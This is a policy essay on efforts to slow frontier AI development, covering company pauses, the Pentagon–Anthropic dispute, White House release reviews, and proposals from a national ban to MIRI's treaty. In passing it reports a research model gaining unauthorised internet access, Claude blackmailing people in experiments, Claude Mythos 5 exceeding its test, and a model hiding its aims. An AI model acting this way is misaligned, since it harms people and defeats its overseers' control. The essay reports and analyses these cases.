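If OpenAI had collapsed after its board fired Altman in 2023, many of its researchers would probably have gone on doing the same work at Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. When an AI company closes, the owners of the data centres it used would also look for new tenants. If a better-run rival took over a large stock of chips from a badly run company that had closed, frontier AI might well advance faster than before.

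It also matters which company closes. Using the invented figures from earlier, removing a careful company does harm unless the reduced competition cuts every other company's risk by at least an eighth. The world would also lose the company's safety research, such as Anthropic's experiments on why Claude blackmailed people. Someone who accepts the strong form of the method view can ignore which company closes, but on that view a few months' delay isn't much use either, unless it leads to a longer one.

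### Companies that pause

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause won't noticeably change when anyone builds superintelligence. It was more like closing a chemical plant to repair a valve, and it makes most sense on the builder view. If the repairs work, OpenAI will be safer whatever its rivals did in the meantime, so the replacement argument hardly applies.

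Anthropic announced a different kind of pause on 30 November. Parekh reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to work on security and alignment.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which the estimate accompanies, calls Amodei's post a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. The estimate is about as small as the replacement argument would lead us to expect, since Anthropic would continue smaller experiments during the delay while its rivals continued all their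 work. If one rival is ten days behind, even a complete six-week stop at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by at most ten days.

The pause could do more if other companies copied it. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the pause to cost the company much. That makes it easy to imitate, but also poor evidence that a company would accept a pause that cost it a lot.

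Some protesters have tried to avoid the replacement argument. In September 2025, people went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. Michael Trazzi, one of the London strikers, wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did too. This asks much less of DeepMind than stopping alone, because it wouldn't have to stop while a major rival continued. If every company made the same promise, they would in effect have an agreement, although somebody would still have to check that everyone had stopped.

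### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can do more to a company than protesters can, and in 2026 the American government acted against Anthropic. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. Its terms for national security work prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the next events from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. MeriTalk reports that President Trump also told federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

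The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but doesn't let the government punish Anthropic outside its Pentagon contract.

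On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, written on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would.

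The quarrel began over who decides what the military may do with Claude, so it is mainly about how AI is used and the concentration of power. It has done little to slow AI development. Eight months after Hegseth's declaration, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

The replacement argument also works against Anthropic here. If Anthropic refuses to let a military use its model for surveillance, the military can buy AI from a company with looser terms. Refusing keeps Anthropic's model out of the work, which is a good moral reason to refuse, but the surveillance may still happen. A law against that use of AI would bind every supplier.

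The dispute may affect other companies more than Anthropic. In its rehearing request, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic has a stake in the case, but the worry is reasonable. Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on other companies seeing restraint rewarded, but in this case they saw Anthropic lose a customer and spend months in court.

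### White House control over releases

In June 2026 Trump also signed an order asking developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release. The review is voluntary, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to Just Security, the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority.

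That month's restrictions looked much less voluntary. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both models entirely. Officials then judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to be about as capable and asked the company to restrict it too. OpenAI complied, and the government approved the first customers one by one.

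RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly said it didn't believe such a process should become "the long-term default". The restrictions didn't last, and by November both companies were selling newer models to the public.

The system behind them has lasted longer. The administration finished its review framework in August but still hadn't published it in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That could be harmful, because a British government institute caught Claude Mythos 5 going beyond its test.

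These interventions came one company at a time, but they were closer to a rule about models than to a punishment. The government restricted Anthropic's models when they reached a certain level of hacking skill, and did the same to OpenAI's when they reached that level. But outsiders can't read the rule. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based," according to PYMNTS.

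A short hold on release can be useful because it gives hospitals and software companies time to fix flaws before criminals get a new tool, and it stops trailing developers from distilling the model. OpenAI objected that it also keeps the tool from the people fixing those flaws. A hold doesn't prevent the developer from using the model privately to build the next one, so it addresses misuse much better than misalignment or recursive self-improvement.

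*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would leave out cheaper open models, which is a larger gap. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 match the leading models' hacking skills within months, so with that exemption the government can delay the spread of a skill but can't prevent it.

### Proposals to slow everyone

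Four proposals would slow every developer or prepare for a slowdown. MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the American government. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress hasn't passed. In November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law.

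| Proposal | View of the danger | Enforcement | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | All developers share it, and racing makes it worse | None yet; it asks for the tools | Small for now, but a government could misuse the tools |
| Amodei's principles | Careful builders can manage it if they have time | Audits, evaluators inside companies, waiting periods, power to block training | Slower American progress, and more power for regulators |
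| Sanders and Casar's bill | Nobody should build superintelligence | A federal ban and a new department | Lost benefits, and a lead for foreign developers |
| MIRI's treaty | Nobody can build it safely with present methods | Inspections, chip tracking, limits on training and research | Lost benefits, intrusive checks, and great power for the enforcers |

### The employees' letter

The letter's signatories want the United States to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They give a version of the replacement argument, that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This argument is more convincing from people inside the companies than from an executive explaining why his own firm must carry on.

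Building the tools early is a sensible precaution even for someone who doubts that a slowdown will be necessary. The economics writer Noah Smith has such doubts. His *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews arguments that research ideas are getting harder to find and that each step of progress takes more effort than the last. If those arguments are right, AI will speed up its own development less than the signatories fear, and the same slowdown would improve safety less. METR's findings at Anthropic so far point the other way.

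### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that building AI too fast is reckless but that not building it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the call for a slowdown, Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*).

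Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse but didn't trust the industry to restrain itself. He noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

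The November proposals partly answer him. Amodei now wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators with the same access as employees, and lets the government block risky training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the thinking behind them "the Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That theory is the most optimistic form of the builder view, and if it is wrong, evaluators will clearly see a problem that nobody can fix.

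The most unusual proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. For a company that produces a new generation every 120 days and uses it immediately, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 12%, to 134 days. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 180 and 210 days, cutting the number of generations from three a year to about two. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

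David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The criticism partly applies to the audits, which would burden new competitors more. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of a $20 billion research budget but 2.5% of a $2 billion one. The criticism applies much less to the waiting period, which hurts the leader most, because a rival three months behind could close most of that gap while the leader waited.

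The unpublished White House framework is a better example of rules that favour incumbents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had seen the framework but open-source developers were mostly left out. With a published law, a small company can at least find out what it has to do.

Lifland argues, against Amodei, that a domestic slowdown can't make the risk very small. He thinks reducing it that far would take many years, and America's lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

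They disagree about the danger as well as about China. A wait of 60 to 90 days may be about right if operational excellence is enough, but it is far too short if nobody will know how to align a superintelligence for many years. Lifland's plan is also a gamble, since China might respond to a pause by negotiating or by catching up.

### A national ban

Sanders and Casar's bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. If that is right, the list of traits is too broad, but Congress could shorten it. Also in November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

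A ban in the United States alone would have the same weakness as closing one company, because rivals could continue the work. It would delay superintelligence by about the American lead over the next country, plus any time foreign developers lost by having no American models to copy. Researchers could emigrate, as they can now change employers. But the United States has more control over its rivals than any single company has over its own, because it can restrict exports of the chips they need. With strict chip controls, a national ban could delay superintelligence by much more than the American lead.

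### A treaty on chips and research

MIRI's draft is meant to avoid the replacement problem by having the United States and China lead a coalition that limits every developer. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

The chip limit helps enforce the limit of 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so 16 of them would take around five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A small team hiding just below the chip limit therefore couldn't get far. A large data centre would be hard to hide because of the electricity and equipment it needs.

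Limits on chips would weaken as methods improved. At the rate of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little under six years. MIRI therefore wants to stop research that reduces the computing power needed to build dangerous AI. This is by far the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't detect an algorithm that someone has memorized. American courts also rarely let the government block publication in advance. In 1979, the government tried to block an article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, but gave up after similar information appeared elsewhere.

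The treaty would also stop useful work. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and even if he is much too hopeful, a long halt would mean deaths that AI could have prevented. The halt is still justified if MIRI is right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but the case for it is much weaker if careful companies could make the risk small. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

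### Who gets to say no

All four proposals would give somebody the power, or at least the means, to stop AI development. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions. These might begin with safety and later extend to what models may say. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this worry plausible, because the government that would decide whether a training run was safe has already excluded a company that refused to allow mass surveillance.

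A law can limit this power. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes binding standards for any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Senior officials could order dangerous work to stop immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe and imminent harm. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. These limits would make it harder to use a safety order to settle a contract dispute. But officials might be unable to prove the danger to a judge if a model hides its aims.

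The AI Futures Project also worries about concentration of power. Its July plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Spreading power makes a takeover by one company or government less likely, but it also means inspectors must watch more developers and more parties could break the agreement. MIRI's coalition would be simpler to run, but smaller countries would have to trust Washington and Beijing to obey the limits they enforced on everyone else.
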